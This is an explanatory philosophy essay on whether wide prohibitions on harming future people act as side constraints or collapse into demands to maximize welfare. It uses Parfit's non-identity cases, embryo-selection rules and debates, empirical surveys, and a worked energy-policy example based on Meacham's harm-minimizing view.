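# Wide prohibitions on harming future people: side constraints or demands to maximize welfare

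## What a wide prohibition on harm says, and what makes a rule a side constraint

A wide prohibition on harm is a moral rule about people who do not exist yet. It forbids an agent to create someone who fares worse, or to make someone fare worse, than a different person (the "replacement") would have fared if the agent had acted otherwise and that person had existed instead. These rules belong to population ethics, which studies acts that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. Ordinary rules against harm give strange results for such acts, and the comparison with a replacement is meant to fix this.

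An ordinary rule against harm, such as the rule against assault, excludes a few acts and leaves people free to choose among the rest. A person can obey it by doing nothing. Philosophers call this kind of rule a side constraint. A wide prohibition may work differently. If every future person has to fare at least as well as anyone who could have taken their place, perhaps the only permitted act is the one that produces the best-off people available. The rule would then be worded as a prohibition but in effect require people to maximize welfare, an outcome this report calls "collapse."

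### Ruth, Sarah and Clare

Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, compared three imagined women.

Ruth is pregnant. The child she is carrying will die of a disease at forty unless Ruth accepts a painless treatment, which would let the child live to eighty. Refusing would clearly be wrong, because it would be much worse for her child.

Sarah has not conceived, and any child she conceives will have the same disease and die at forty. The disease has no earlier effects, so the child's life is likely to be well worth living. Sarah and her husband strongly want a child, and no child is available for them to adopt. Most people would not think it wrong for Sarah to conceive and have a child.

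Clare has a choice that Sarah lacks. If she conceives now, her child will have the disease and die at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a child who lives to eighty. Most people think she ought to wait.

Clare's two possible children are different people. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that sperm and egg cells do not survive for long, and that even a split-second delay would probably bring a different sperm to the egg. So the child who dies at forty could never have been the one who lives to eighty. That child gets forty good years, and the alternative was never to exist. Nobody else is worse off either. The non-identity problem is that Clare's act still looks wrong even though it is worse for no one.

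If Clare conceives now, that is not worse for any particular person. This is easy to miss because "if Clare conceives now, that will be worse for her child" sounds true. It is true if "her child" means whoever turns out to be Clare's child, since that person will have a shorter life if she does not wait. But "her child" can also refer to one particular person, and on that reading the sentence is false.

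Some philosophers say that acts like Clare's violate a right of the child, show the child too little respect, or harm the child in some special sense that does not require making anyone worse off. Parfit answers that Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, since each creates a person who will have about forty good years. If this treatment were itself wrong, Sarah would be guilty too. The difference is that Clare, unlike Sarah, could easily have had a different child with twice the lifespan, and that child never exists.

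This argument depends on the judgement that Sarah does nothing wrong, so anyone who condemns both women can reject it. Everyone else needs a solution that makes the verdict on an act depend on how a merely possible person would have fared. This requirement raises the suspicion that a wide prohibition collapses into a demand to maximize welfare, because a rule that condemns Clare for what else she could have produced already looks much like a rule about producing the best outcome.

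### Narrow and wide principles

On a narrow view, a person is worse off only if that same person would otherwise have fared better. In Parfit's strong form of this view, an outcome cannot be worse, and an act cannot be wrong, if it is worse for nobody. Anyone who thinks Clare ought to wait has to reject the strong form. His weak form, the Weak Narrow Principle, is only that an outcome is in one way worse if it is worse for people. This leaves open whether Clare acts wrongly, but gives no reason to think she does.

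His own proposal, the Wide Principle, is that one outcome is in one way worse than another if the people in it benefit less than the people in the other outcome would have, even when these are different people. Because the outcome is worse only "in one way", other considerations can still count in its favor.

When the same people will exist whatever happens, the weak narrow and wide principles agree. Ruth's refusal, for example, is worse for her child and also benefits people less. The principles disagree about Clare, whose early child loses nothing but receives much less than the later child would have.

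Clare's is a same-number case, because one child will exist either way and her choice determines only which one. Sarah's is a different-number case, since she chooses between having one child and having none. A wide comparison works best in same-number cases, because everyone who will exist can be matched with someone who might have existed instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists would require an agent to bring a better-off person into existence in place of a worse-off one only when the substitution is one for one.

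Philosophers also disagree about how strong any such reason is. Parfit holds that it makes no moral difference whether a bad effect is worse for particular people. On the rival "Two-Tier View", the reasons against Clare's act are real but weaker than the reasons against Ruth's. A supporter of this view could still accept a wide prohibition, though presumably one that is more easily overridden when obeying it has serious drawbacks.

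### Three ways to build the comparison

Philosophers have offered several explanations of how a person can compare badly with somebody who never exists. Three matter here because they lead to different versions of the rule.

Parfit relies on the claim that causing someone to have a life worth living benefits that person. Following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, he calls this an existential benefit. The obvious objection is that a benefit must leave someone better off than they would otherwise have been, and a person who had never existed would not have been in any state at all. Parfit replies that most good things are good in themselves. Friendship is better than loneliness, but that is not what makes it good. The argument is more persuasive when applied to harm. Suppose that Sam will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. The suffering is plainly bad for Sam, even though Sam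 would not otherwise have existed. If we accept that a life can be bad for someone in this way, it is hard to deny that a life can be good for someone in the same way.

If we allow existential benefits, Clare benefits the early child by giving it forty years of life, though she could have given a different child eighty. The early child is not a victim, because Clare has only benefited it by less than she could have benefited someone else. Calling that shortfall a harm stretches the word, and a prohibition that does so forbids giving too small a benefit.

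Caspar Hare, a philosopher at MIT, uses an ambiguity in the phrase "her child". Philosophers call a claim de re when it concerns a particular individual, and de dicto when it concerns whoever fits a description. A football fan who wants the team's goalkeeper to be taller next season usually wants a different goalkeeper, so the wish is de dicto. In the same sense, Clare can make things worse for her child by conceiving now, because whoever is her child will then live to forty instead of eighty. Hare summarizes his 2007 paper "Voices From Another World" by saying that it sometimes matters how the person who would have been in your position would have fared, even if that person never exists. He connects this concern with the duties of certain roles.

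The de dicto reading is close to how parents talk, but its weakness is that it depends on the choice of description. Any two people share some description, such as "a person born this century", so defenders of the reading have to explain why "my child" matters morally when a phrase made up for the occasion does not.

The last construction changes who counts as the same person. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham starts from the philosopher David Lewis's theory that a statement about what could have happened to someone is true because of a similar enough person, a counterpart, in another possible world. Meacham proposes that, for moral purposes, we pair up as many people as possible across different outcomes. Two different children can then be counterparts, so one can be worse off than "they" would have been.

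Meacham's worked example resembles Clare's case and also comes from Parfit's earlier writing. A girl of fourteen could have a child now or wait until she is twenty-one. Meacham assumes that her welfare is 10 either way, and that the child's is 5 if born now and 10 if born later. He measures an option's harm by adding up how far each person in it falls short of the highest welfare that they, or their counterparts, have in any available outcome. If the two possible children are not counterparts, each has the only level available to them, so neither option does harm and the girl may choose either. If they are counterparts, the early birth does 5 units of harm and the late birth does none, so she ought to wait.

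This gives the early child a complaint of its own, which Parfit's construction does not. But it relies on a notion of "same person" adjusted to give the right moral answers, and Meacham concedes that a critic might reasonably deny that such a view is really about effects on persons. His rule also permits an option only when no other option does less harm. It therefore has the form of an instruction to minimize harm, and being stated in terms of harm does not by itself make it a constraint.

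### From ranking outcomes to forbidding acts

The Wide Principle is not yet a prohibition. Parfit says that in this part of his essay he is asking which outcomes are better or worse, not which acts are permissible. A ranking of outcomes does not decide what anyone must do. For example, Parfit thinks we can defensibly claim that we ought to save our own children rather than a larger number of strangers' children, while admitting that things go worse if more children die.

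Parfit does offer one principle linking making things worse to acting wrongly, in reply to the philosopher David Boonin. Boonin discusses Wilma, who avoids the inconvenience of taking some pills by conceiving a child with a disease or disability instead of a different, healthy child. He accepts that Wilma makes things much worse but argues that her act is not wrong because it is worse for nobody. He compares it with failing to send an aid agency a fairly small sum that would save a distant child, which most people do not think wrong even though sending the money would be better. Parfit answers that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some other available act would be worse for nobody, would violate nobody's rights and would have no other moral flaw.

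That principle condemns Wilma and Clare, and it is less demanding than a requirement to do the best. It applies only where things would go *much* worse, and only where the better act would not place a heavy burden on the mother. But it condemns an act for lowering the value of the outcome, whereas a rule against harm is supposed to condemn an act for what it does to somebody.

A defender of a wide prohibition therefore has to state the rule separately. The simplest version is "Do not create a person who will fare worse than an available replacement." It leaves open which replacements count as available, how much worse the person may fare before the rule is broken, and what burden excuses the agent. Meacham has less to add, because he thinks the interesting question is what we ought to do and cares about rankings of worlds only as far as they bear on it.

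### What a side constraint is

The term "side constraint" comes from political philosophy. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) describes two ways a moral theory can treat rights. It can build them into the goal, so that everyone should act to minimize total rights violations, weighted by seriousness. He calls this a "utilitarianism of rights". Or it can treat rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuing their goals.

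His example is a mob, angry over a crime, that is killing and burning in part of a town. Someone could calm the mob by punishing a person he knows to be innocent. He should do so if the goal is to minimize violations, since one violation prevents many, but he is not permitted to if the innocent person's right is a side constraint.

Nozick also describes a mixed theory, on which an agent sets aside every act that violates the constraints and then maximizes some goal among the acts that remain. He adds that he does not mean to imply that morality contains any compulsory goal. This matters for whether a wide prohibition on harm collapses into a demand to maximize welfare, because a side constraint only rules out some options. If no other moral requirement applies to the remaining options, the agent may choose freely among them.

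One might try to rewrite every constraint as a goal. In a footnote, Nozick considers giving "my violating a right" an infinite negative weight, so that no good result could outweigh it, but he dismisses the device as gimmicky. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, takes the general idea more seriously and argues that constraints fit best in a theory that assigns each agent ends of their own, such as keeping their own promises. Saying that a theory tells agents to "maximize" therefore does little to settle whether it includes constraints. Collapse concerns a more specific rule, which scores options by how well the people in them fare and permits only those with the highest score.

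Under Portmore's definition, a moral view contains a constraint against a kind of act if it forbids an agent to perform that act even to prevent two or more other people from each performing a morally comparable one. Commonsense morality has such a constraint against breaking promises, because I may not break mine even to stop two other people from breaking equally serious ones. Such a rule is agent-relative because it gives each person a concern with their own breaches, and the total number of breaches does not determine what that person may do.

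The word "comparable" matters because classical utilitarianism, the theory that everyone should maximize total well-being, seems at first to forbid failing to maximize even when one failure would prevent two. Suppose my act destroys 10 units of well-being and stops two other people from destroying 3 each. The net loss is 4, so utilitarianism forbids my act. But my breach is far graver than either of theirs. If each of the three acts destroyed 3 units, mine would produce a net gain of 3 and would no longer be a failure to maximize. Rephrasing "maximize" as "never fail to maximize" therefore does not turn it into a constraint. We can test a wide prohibition in the same way, by making the breaches equal.

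Side constraints can have exceptions. Nozick leaves open whether they yield in a catastrophe. Portmore notes that exceptions can be written into the constraint itself, as in a rule that forbids killing an innocent person who poses no threat, unless the killing produces some very large amount of good. A wide prohibition could likewise exempt trivial differences in welfare and still be a side constraint.

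A wide prohibition can have the form of a side constraint, but its defenders cannot easily use Nozick's justification for that form. He grounds constraints in the separateness of persons: each person has only one life, and sacrificing someone for others uses that person and gives them nothing in return. Nobody is sacrificed when Clare conceives early. The child who dies at forty gave up nothing for anyone else, and the child who would have lived to eighty never exists and so cannot be used. Defenders of a wide prohibition therefore need a different explanation of why it should take the form of a side constraint.

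The ordinary picture also distinguishes doing harm from allowing it. On the conception of rights that Nozick describes, attacking people violates their rights, but failing to provide them with things they greatly need does not. Course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* apply this distinction to a sheriff who faces a mob. The sheriff may not kill an innocent person, and may save the mob's victims by permissible means, but has no duty under the constraint to save them. The constraint therefore imposes only one requirement, although there seemed to be two in conflict. Because only doing harm breaches a constraint, a person can normally satisfy every constraint at once by holding back. Parfit similarly observes of harm in general that we can avoid giving people grounds for complaint in a purely negative way, "by doing nothing".

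### Three tests

These features of an ordinary constraint give three questions to put to a wide prohibition in each of the cases that follow.

1. Does the rule usually leave the agent several permitted options?
2. Does it forbid the agent to break it once in order to stop others from breaking it more often?
3. Is there always some way to comply, such as refraining?

A side constraint usually permits several options, but even a simple one can leave only one. If a person must either commit murder or walk away, the rule against murder permits only walking away, but that doesn't make it a demand to maximize welfare. We have to compare the two kinds of rule over many choices, because a maximizing rule permits only one option in every choice unless options tie for best.

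The question about other people's breaches distinguishes a rule that limits one's own conduct from a rule that aims to keep the total number of breaches low, but it does not distinguish constraints from every maximizing rule. For example, a rule requiring each parent to have the best-off child they could, whatever other parents did, would be agent-relative and so pass this test. It would still fail the test about options, because it would dictate which child to have.

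An agent with a finite list of options can always obey a maximizing rule, because one option scores highest or several tie, but refraining from action may not be enough to obey it. A prohibition, unlike a maximizing rule, can forbid every option on the list, which would make compliance impossible.

Clare's choice doesn't settle any of the three questions. She can have a child who lives to forty or a child who lives to eighty. The wide prohibition rules out the shorter life, which leaves the longer one. A maximizing rule also selects the longer one, as does a rule against having a child with a lifespan under sixty whenever a longer-lived child is possible. When there are only two options and one is better, forbidding the worse has the same result as requiring the better. The story also doesn't include anyone else who threatens to break the rule, or describe staying childless as an option.

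In another of Parfit's examples, you can either save a stranger at great risk to your own life or do nothing. Neither act is wrong, and the rescue is admirable. Now suppose you could also save both that stranger and a second one at the same risk. Saving only one becomes wrong, because a person who is going to take the risk anyway ought to save both. Doing nothing has the worst outcome of the three, but it presumably remains permissible, since the risk is no smaller than before. The rule behind these judgements compares an act with its alternatives, as a wide prohibition does, but it does not require the best outcome. If the only options were saving one stranger or saving both, the rule would give the same verdicts as one that does.

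## Choosing one embryo out of ten

Clare chose between two possible children. A couple using in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which a clinic fertilizes eggs outside the body, may have as many as ten embryos and want only one child, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. With that many options, ruling out the bad embryos no longer means requiring the best one, so the exact wording of a wide prohibition starts to matter.

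Suppose a couple has ten embryos and will implant one. A test shows the expected lifetime welfare of the person who would develop from each embryo, on a scale where 0 is a life with as much bad as good. The scores are 41, 58, 63, 66, 70, 71, 74, 77, 79 and 80, so all ten lives would be well worth living.

The simplest wide prohibition is "Leave no child worse off than an available replacement." If the couple implants the 79, they break this rule, because their child will fare worse than the 80 would have. Implanting any of the eight lower embryos breaks it for the same reason. Only the 80 has no better replacement, so the rule permits exactly what "implant the embryo with the highest expected welfare" permits. The same is true for any number of embryos.

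Suppose the clinic then produces an eleventh embryo, which scores 82. The rule now forbids implanting the embryo that scored 80, which had been the only permitted choice, although neither that embryo nor the couple has changed. An eleventh embryo scoring 50 would not have changed the permitted choice. If embryos arrive in random order, the second has a one in two chance of being the best so far, the third has a one in three chance, and so on. As the list grows from one to ten, the permitted choice therefore changes 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 times on average, or about 1.9 times. However long the list gets, the couple may implant only one embryo from it, unless several tie for the top score.

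Two small changes of wording give different results.

| Rule | Permitted among the ten | Permitted once the 82 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Leave no child worse off than an available replacement | 80 | 82 |
| Leave no child more than 10 points worse off than an available replacement | 70, 71, 74, 77, 79, 80 | 74, 77, 79, 80, 82 |
| Do not implant an embryo below 60 if one at 60 or above is available | 63, 66, 70, 71, 74, 77, 79, 80 | the same eight, and 82 |

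The rule with a fixed threshold of 60 also depends on what else is available. If all ten embryos scored below 60, the couple could implant any of them, but adding one embryo that scored 65 would rule out all ten. This can happen only once. After that, each additional embryo above 60 adds to the couple's options. The rule with a 10-point margin is closer to a maximizing rule, because its cut-off rises with the top score. It leaves the couple some choice, but adding an embryo with a high enough score can always rule out some that were previously allowed.

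### Procreative beneficence

Someone who words a rule as a prohibition may not want it to require parents to have the best child they can, but the bioethicist Julian Savulescu has defended that requirement since 2001 under the name "procreative beneficence". In *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, Savulescu and Kahane (2009) argue that anyone planning to become a parent has "a significant moral reason" to pick the possible child whose genes give the best prospect of well-being. Savulescu told Motherboard that a couple with ten embryos ought to test them and select for genes associated with a better life as well as against disease, "other things being equal".

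Savulescu's principle ranks the possible children directly, so a couple can violate it without harming anyone, and he doesn't have to explain how the child at 79 could have a complaint. It applies only to couples who have already decided to have a child, so it doesn't require anyone to reproduce.

Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, accuses Savulescu of confusing reasons with obligations. Parents plainly have some reason to want the best for their children, but the claim that they are morally obliged to try to produce the best child possible is much more radical. Sparrow finds such an obligation implausible even in ordinary parenting, since the best parents don't do everything that would be best for their children. A mother who takes a job in a town with slightly worse schools usually hasn't wronged anyone.

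The 2009 version of the principle uses the word "reason", though the paper's title still uses "obligation". The weaker word helps couples whose situation is complicated, because other reasons can outweigh this one, such as the cost of testing or a dislike of ranking one's future children. It helps much less in the case of the ten embryos, where the scores are the only difference between the options. If a couple has a reason to implant the embryo that scored 80 and no reason to implant any other, it is natural to conclude that they ought to implant it.

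Someone who rejects that conclusion has to say that a reason can favor an act without requiring it, as the reason to save a stranger at great risk to oneself does. But that rescue is optional because of the risk to the rescuer, and the couple gives up nothing by implanting the 80 instead of the 79. So when nothing else is at stake, "a significant moral reason" probably leaves couples no more freedom than a duty would.

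Sparrow also objects that Savulescu's argument requires parents to become complicit in racist and homophobic oppression. Prejudice lowers its targets' expected welfare, so a rule of choosing the embryo with the highest expected welfare will steer parents away from children whom other people are likely to mistreat.

Savulescu and Kahane reply to a related complaint, that the principle favors typical bodies and minds. They treat disability as bad only because of its effects on well-being, which vary with the person and the circumstances, and say that the principle "does not privilege the normal". This does not answer Sparrow and may even help him, because if well-being depends on circumstances, those circumstances include other people's bigotry, which will affect the embryo's score. A defender could count complicity among the "other things" that must be equal, but would then have to admit that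 couples should sometimes pass over the embryo with the highest expected welfare.

Finally, Sparrow argues that an obligation to choose the "best child" has more in common with the "old" eugenics than Savulescu acknowledges. Savulescu also defends reproductive autonomy, so he is not asking the state to enforce the principle. This answers the worry about coercion, but the principle still implies that every couple who knowingly implants the 79 has fallen short morally.

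### The British rule

British law contains a wide prohibition of another kind. Under section 14 of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008, which amended an Act of 1990, embryos known to have certain genetic abnormalities "must not be preferred" to embryos not known to have them. The rule applies to abnormalities that bring a significant risk of serious disability, serious illness or another serious medical condition. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* (2008) describe it as a condition of a clinic's license to provide treatment.

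The comparison in this clause is wide because the objection to selecting an affected embryo depends on which other embryos the clinic could have implanted.

Suppose that the embryos scoring 41 and 58 have serious abnormalities and the other eight do not. The clinic may not prefer either of these two to the rest. The clause does not restrict the choice among the other eight, so the couple may implant the embryo scoring 63 if they like. They have this freedom because of the word "serious", which lets them choose any embryo without a serious abnormality, however much better another might do.

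The words "known" and "preferred" limit the rule further. A couple who decline testing have no embryo *known* to be affected, so they cannot break the rule by implanting one. They can comply by not testing, just as people can normally comply with a side constraint by not acting. They cannot satisfy procreative beneficence this way, since Savulescu thinks they ought to test. If all ten embryos turn out to be affected, the couple have no unaffected embryo to pass over, so the clause as worded does not stop them from implanting one of the ten.

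The British rule is a license condition that applies to a clinic's own selections. It doesn't allow a clinic to make one forbidden selection to prevent several elsewhere. Procreative beneficence is similar in this respect, since it applies to each couple's choice about their own child. The two differ in how many options they leave and in whether a couple can comply by declining to select.

The clause drew criticism on behalf of deaf people before it became law. Wellcome Genome Campus' *Reproductive liberty and deafness*, published in May 2008 while the bill was in Parliament, called for the clause to be amended or deleted. According to the article, the clause was meant to stop people from selecting deaf donors in order to have a deaf child. One result would be that deaf parents could not use embryo testing to choose a deaf child, while hearing parents could still use it to avoid one.

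Defenders of the clause can't reply that it protects the deaf child, because that child would owe its existence to the selection. They have to rely on the wide comparison, which says that parents who could have either of two children should not pick the one who will have a serious condition. They can add that this is a judgement about a condition and implies nothing about the worth of deaf people. The reply is coherent, but it assumes that deafness is serious in the relevant sense, which many deaf parents deny. A couple who expect their child to flourish in a signing household could accept the rule but deny that it applies to them.

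The couple would find it harder to win the dispute under procreative beneficence than under the British rule, which leaves them free to choose if they can show that deafness falls below the threshold of seriousness. Savulescu and Kahane's account of disability lets the couple argue that deafness would do little to lower a child's well-being in their home. But they would have to show that the deaf child could expect to do at least as well as *every* alternative.

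### Finer predictions

How much the two rules differ in practice depends on what parents can find out. A test that detects only serious disease would identify the two affected embryos but would not distinguish between the other eight. A maximizing rule would then permit any of those eight, just as the British rule does. If a more detailed test shows which of the eight is best, the maximizing rule permits only that one, while the British rule still permits all eight.

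Companies now sell tests that try to make these finer distinctions. They use polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's risk of a disease or likely level of a trait. In 2021, the American company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby born after this kind of selection. The market has since moved well beyond disease:

- Orchid Health, in California, calculates only health risks, WAER (2026) reported in May. Its competitor Herasight also predicts height, body mass index, longevity and IQ.
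- Nucleus Genomics, in New York, announced a $5,999 service in June 2025. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* criticized the company for promising "genetic optimization" of traits that included intelligence, baldness, eye color and left-handedness. By December 2026 Nucleus was saying that it could screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, and was telling parents they could "have your best baby", according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*.
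- Prices run as high as $50,000, as Small (2026), in *Parents Are Paying $50,000 to Pick Their Babies’ Eye Color and IQ*, reported.

Some companies also combine their predictions into a single ranking. Genomic Prediction has an "embryo health score" and Herasight a "polygenic longevity index", which Astral Codex Ten describes as attempts to measure which embryo is healthiest overall. Herasight says most customers gain one to four years of healthy life for their child. In Astral Codex Ten's trial of the index on a set of twenty embryos, the healthiest gained 1.66 years. A couple would need a single ranking to follow a maximizing rule, but neither score measures welfare.

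The accuracy of the predictions is in dispute. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported in November 2026 that Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, but cautioned that this does not prove a real benefit. Embryos from one couple are siblings, and scores that predict differences among unrelated people can be much less accurate within a family. Emily Merchant of UC Davis says that the latest score for educational attainment accounts for about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5% among siblings and almost none among people of color. Herasight reports in *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* that it tested its scores for 17 diseases within families and considers them ready for use. Porneso (2026) writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that scientists are divided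 and that professional organizations call the companies' promises premature and reckless.

Procreative beneficence is less demanding when a score doesn't help predict how the embryos will fare, because they remain tied in expected well-being and the couple may pick any of them. But even a slightly informative score can break the tie, and a couple who trusted it would have to follow it even when the likely gain was tiny.

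Larger numbers of embryos have a similar effect. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* describes interest in making eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells, which would give couples many more embryos to choose from. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten embryos is on average about 0.54 standard deviations ahead of the second best. With a hundred embryos, the gap shrinks to about 0.36, yet the maximizing rule would forbid ninety-nine choices instead of nine. A threshold rule would forbid choosing only those embryos below the threshold, and the couple would have more acceptable ones.

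British couples have less opportunity to make these comparisons at domestic clinics because, as BioNews explains, polygenic embryo screening is unlawful in the UK. Clinics may test for a genetic abnormality only if the regulator is satisfied that it carries a significant risk of a serious condition. British law thus uses the seriousness of a condition to limit what clinics may look for as well as which embryos they may prefer.

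### What people say about such choices

Philosophers often appeal to the intuition that choices like Clare's are wrong. Researchers have tested whether other people share it.

Doolabh, Caviola, Savulescu and colleagues (2019), in *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, surveyed 763 people who answered an advertisement in the online magazine *Aeon*. Half the respondents had a graduate degree and a fifth had already read about the non-identity problem, so they were not representative of the public. They read an explanation of the problem, then answered questions about Parfit's example of the fourteen-year-old girl who could have a child now or wait, and about a policy of using up natural resources, which would lower future people's quality of life but also change which people would exist.

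Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Their average ratings were nearly neutral on whether the girl acted wrongly (4.05) and whether she harmed her child (3.95). They judged using up resources much more harshly, averaging 2.53 on whether it was wrong and 2.37 on whether it harmed people. The researchers conclude that 47% of respondents in the girl's case and 81% in the resources case seemed to hold a view of harm that does not require making anyone worse off than they would have been. They acknowledge that some of these people may have misunderstood the problem. Both cases involve non-identity, so the difference between the results suggests that people were reacting to something else as well. Many respondents probably had firm opinions about the environment before the survey.

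In a 2022 experiment, the philosophers Kopec and Bruner used the dictator game, in which one player receives a dollar and decides how much to give to another. In their modified version, each possible gift from $0 to $1, in ten-cent steps, was assigned to a different recipient. A player who gave ten cents was therefore not depriving that recipient of fifty cents, which would have gone to somebody else. Average gifts fell from 23.8% of the dollar in the ordinary game to 15.5% in the modified one, and the share of players who kept everything rose from 32% to 45%. This suggests that people feel less obliged to be generous when the recipient could not have received more.

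Another possible explanation is that the modified game has eleven possible recipients instead of one, and people may give less when they can't help everyone in a group or treat them all equally. To separate the two explanations, Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota (2025), in *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?*, added a third version with eleven possible recipients, in which chance picked the recipient regardless of what the player gave. Their 823 American participants played all three versions in random order.

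The researchers found no significant difference in average gifts when they looked only at the first version each person played, so they failed to replicate the earlier result. Across all three versions, people gave 1.1 cents less than in the ordinary game when chance picked the recipient, and 1.4 cents less when the size of the gift did. Those two reductions did not differ significantly, so the larger group probably explains most of the small effect. Still, about 12% of participants gave less when their gift determined the recipient than when chance did. Most participants also agreed that using up resources harms future generations, even after reading the argument that those people would not otherwise have existed.

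The game is only a rough model of creating people, because all eleven recipients already exist and ten of them miss out. Still, the larger and better-controlled experiment found little evidence that people care less about a bad outcome because the recipient could not have had a better one. This supports making wide comparisons of some kind, but it does not show whether people want a threshold or the best available outcome.

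One question in the survey by Doolabh and colleagues comes closer to that issue. It described a couple who could implant either of two embryos, and asked how far doctors should go in testing the embryos and advising the couple. The risk was of microcephaly (an abnormally small head, often with intellectual disability), deafness, or a low but normal IQ. Averaged over the three conditions, 41% of respondents thought doctors should only tell the couple that a test existed, while 26% wanted doctors to test the embryos, report the result and advise against implanting an affected one. Respondents favored testing and selection more for microcephaly than for deafness or low IQ. This fits a rule that applies only to sufficiently serious conditions better than a demand for the best child. But the question was about what doctors should do, and someone who wants doctors to stay out of the decision may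 still think the parents ought to choose the better-off child.

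## Three energy policies and the people who would live under them

A couple who will implant one embryo can rank their options by how well the resulting child would fare. Ranking energy policies is harder for a government because its choice affects millions of people who do not exist yet, and the policy that gives some of them the best lives may give others the worst. A wide prohibition can then forbid every available policy, and the most natural way to fix this turns the prohibition into a demand to maximize total welfare.

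Parfit imagines a large community choosing between two energy policies. The cheaper one would increase global warming, which would greatly lower the quality of life for several centuries and kill many people in floods, droughts, heat waves and hurricanes. But the choice would gradually change who is born, until entirely different people would exist under each policy. As in Clare's case, the cheaper policy would therefore not be worse for any of these later people, including those it killed.

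Parfit thinks that choosing the cheaper policy would clearly be wrong. Boonin defends Wilma's choice of the less healthy child, but he finds such cases more troubling. In his version, a wealthy society raises its standard of living slightly by adopting a risky policy, and five hundred years later toxic waste leaks and kills tens of thousands of people. Boonin calls the claim that adopting the policy would not be wrong the "Even More Implausible Conclusion", but he accepts it because he thinks every other solution is even less plausible.

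A wide prohibition gives the verdict Parfit wants if there are only two policies and everyone would fare better under one of them. Most real choices involve more than two policies, and different policies are better for different people.

### A ban that forbids everything

Suppose a government is choosing among three energy policies. Under each, two people will live in the distant future, and they will be different people under each policy. The numbers give their lifetime welfare, and all these lives are well worth living.

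| Policy | Better-off person | Worse-off person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| B | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 120 |

A strict wide prohibition would forbid any policy under which someone fares worse than their replacement would have fared under another. This rules out A, because a person at 50 fares worse than either person would under C. It rules out B, because the person at 40 does too. It also rules out C, because one of the two people at 60 must have the person at 70 as a replacement. These results hold however we match the people, provided that everyone has exactly one replacement under each other policy. If one of the three policies is to leave things as they are, the government can't comply by doing nothing either.

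If A and C were the only policies, the ban would permit C. When B is also available, the ban forbids C, even though B leaves one person 20 points below anyone under C.

Larger populations make the ban even harder to satisfy. A permitted policy would have to do at least as well as every alternative for the best-off person, for the second best-off, and so on down to the worst-off. If one policy is better for the worst-off and another is better for the best-off, the ban permits neither. Such trade-offs are common in energy policy, so a government will often be unable to comply with the strict ban.

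### Harm as a shortfall

Meacham's Harm Minimizing View, the rule he applies to the fourteen-year-old girl, always permits at least one option, because it requires only that the agent choose an option with the least harm. He assumes that the agent has finitely many options and knows the outcome of each. He calls the highest welfare available to a person or their counterparts that person's "peak". An option's harm is the total amount by which the people in it fall below their peaks.

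To apply this to people who would exist under only one policy, we need to know who their counterparts are. Meacham's "saturating" counterpart relations match people from each outcome to people in each other outcome under four conditions:

1. Nobody has more than one counterpart in the other outcome, and no two people share one.
2. Anyone who already exists at the time of the choice has a counterpart with exactly the same history up to that moment, which in practice means themselves.
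3. As many people as possible have counterparts.
4. Among the matchings that meet the first three conditions, we use one that gives the option the least harm.

Without the fourth condition, we could make a policy look more harmful just by matching its people differently. Meacham also applies the conditions separately in each direction, so one person can have another as a counterpart even if the second person's counterpart is somebody else.

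Under policy A, both people are at 50. One has counterparts at 70 and 60, so their peak is 70. The other has counterparts at 40 and 60, so their peak is 60. They are 20 and 10 below their peaks, so A does 30 units of harm. Under B, the person at 70 is at their peak and the person at 40 is 20 below theirs, so B does 20 units of harm. Under C, both people are at 60, but one has a peak of 70 and the other a peak of 60, so C does 10 units of harm.

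The Harm Minimizing View therefore permits only C, which also has the highest total welfare.

### Why the least harm means the most welfare

As in this example, the option that does the least harm always has the highest total welfare when the same number of people will exist under every option. This follows from Meacham's definitions, though he does not draw the conclusion himself.

Take any number of future people, *n*, and line them up under each policy from best off to worst off. Then match people of the same rank, so that the best-off person under one policy has the best-off person under every other policy as a counterpart, and so on. Let *M*₁ be the highest welfare that the best-off person has under any policy, *M*₂ the highest that the second best-off person has, and so on. These are the peaks. If the people under some policy have welfare *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *wₙ*, its harm is:

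(*M*₁ − *w*₁) + (*M*₂ − *w*₂) + … + (*Mₙ* − *wₙ*)
= (*M*₁ + *M*₂ + … + *Mₙ*) − (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₙ*)

The first bracket on the second line is the same for every policy, and the second bracket is the policy's total welfare. Harm is therefore a constant minus total welfare, so the policy with the highest total always does the least harm. In the example, the constant is 70 + 60 = 130, and subtracting totals of 100, 110 and 120 gives harms of 30, 20 and 10.

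Matching by rank also meets Meacham's fourth condition. Suppose the policy with the most people above some level of welfare, say 55, has seven of them. Whichever policy we start from, those seven must be the counterparts of seven different people (or be those people themselves), so at least seven people have peaks above 55. Matching by rank gives exactly seven. The same is true at every other level, so no other matching can make the sum of the peaks lower.

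One of Meacham's examples fits the formula. The first option gives ten people a welfare of 10 and another ten people 5, while the second gives all twenty people 9. He calculates a harm of 40 for the first option and 10 for the second. Total welfare is 150 under the first and 180 under the second, so harm and total welfare add up to 190 in both cases.

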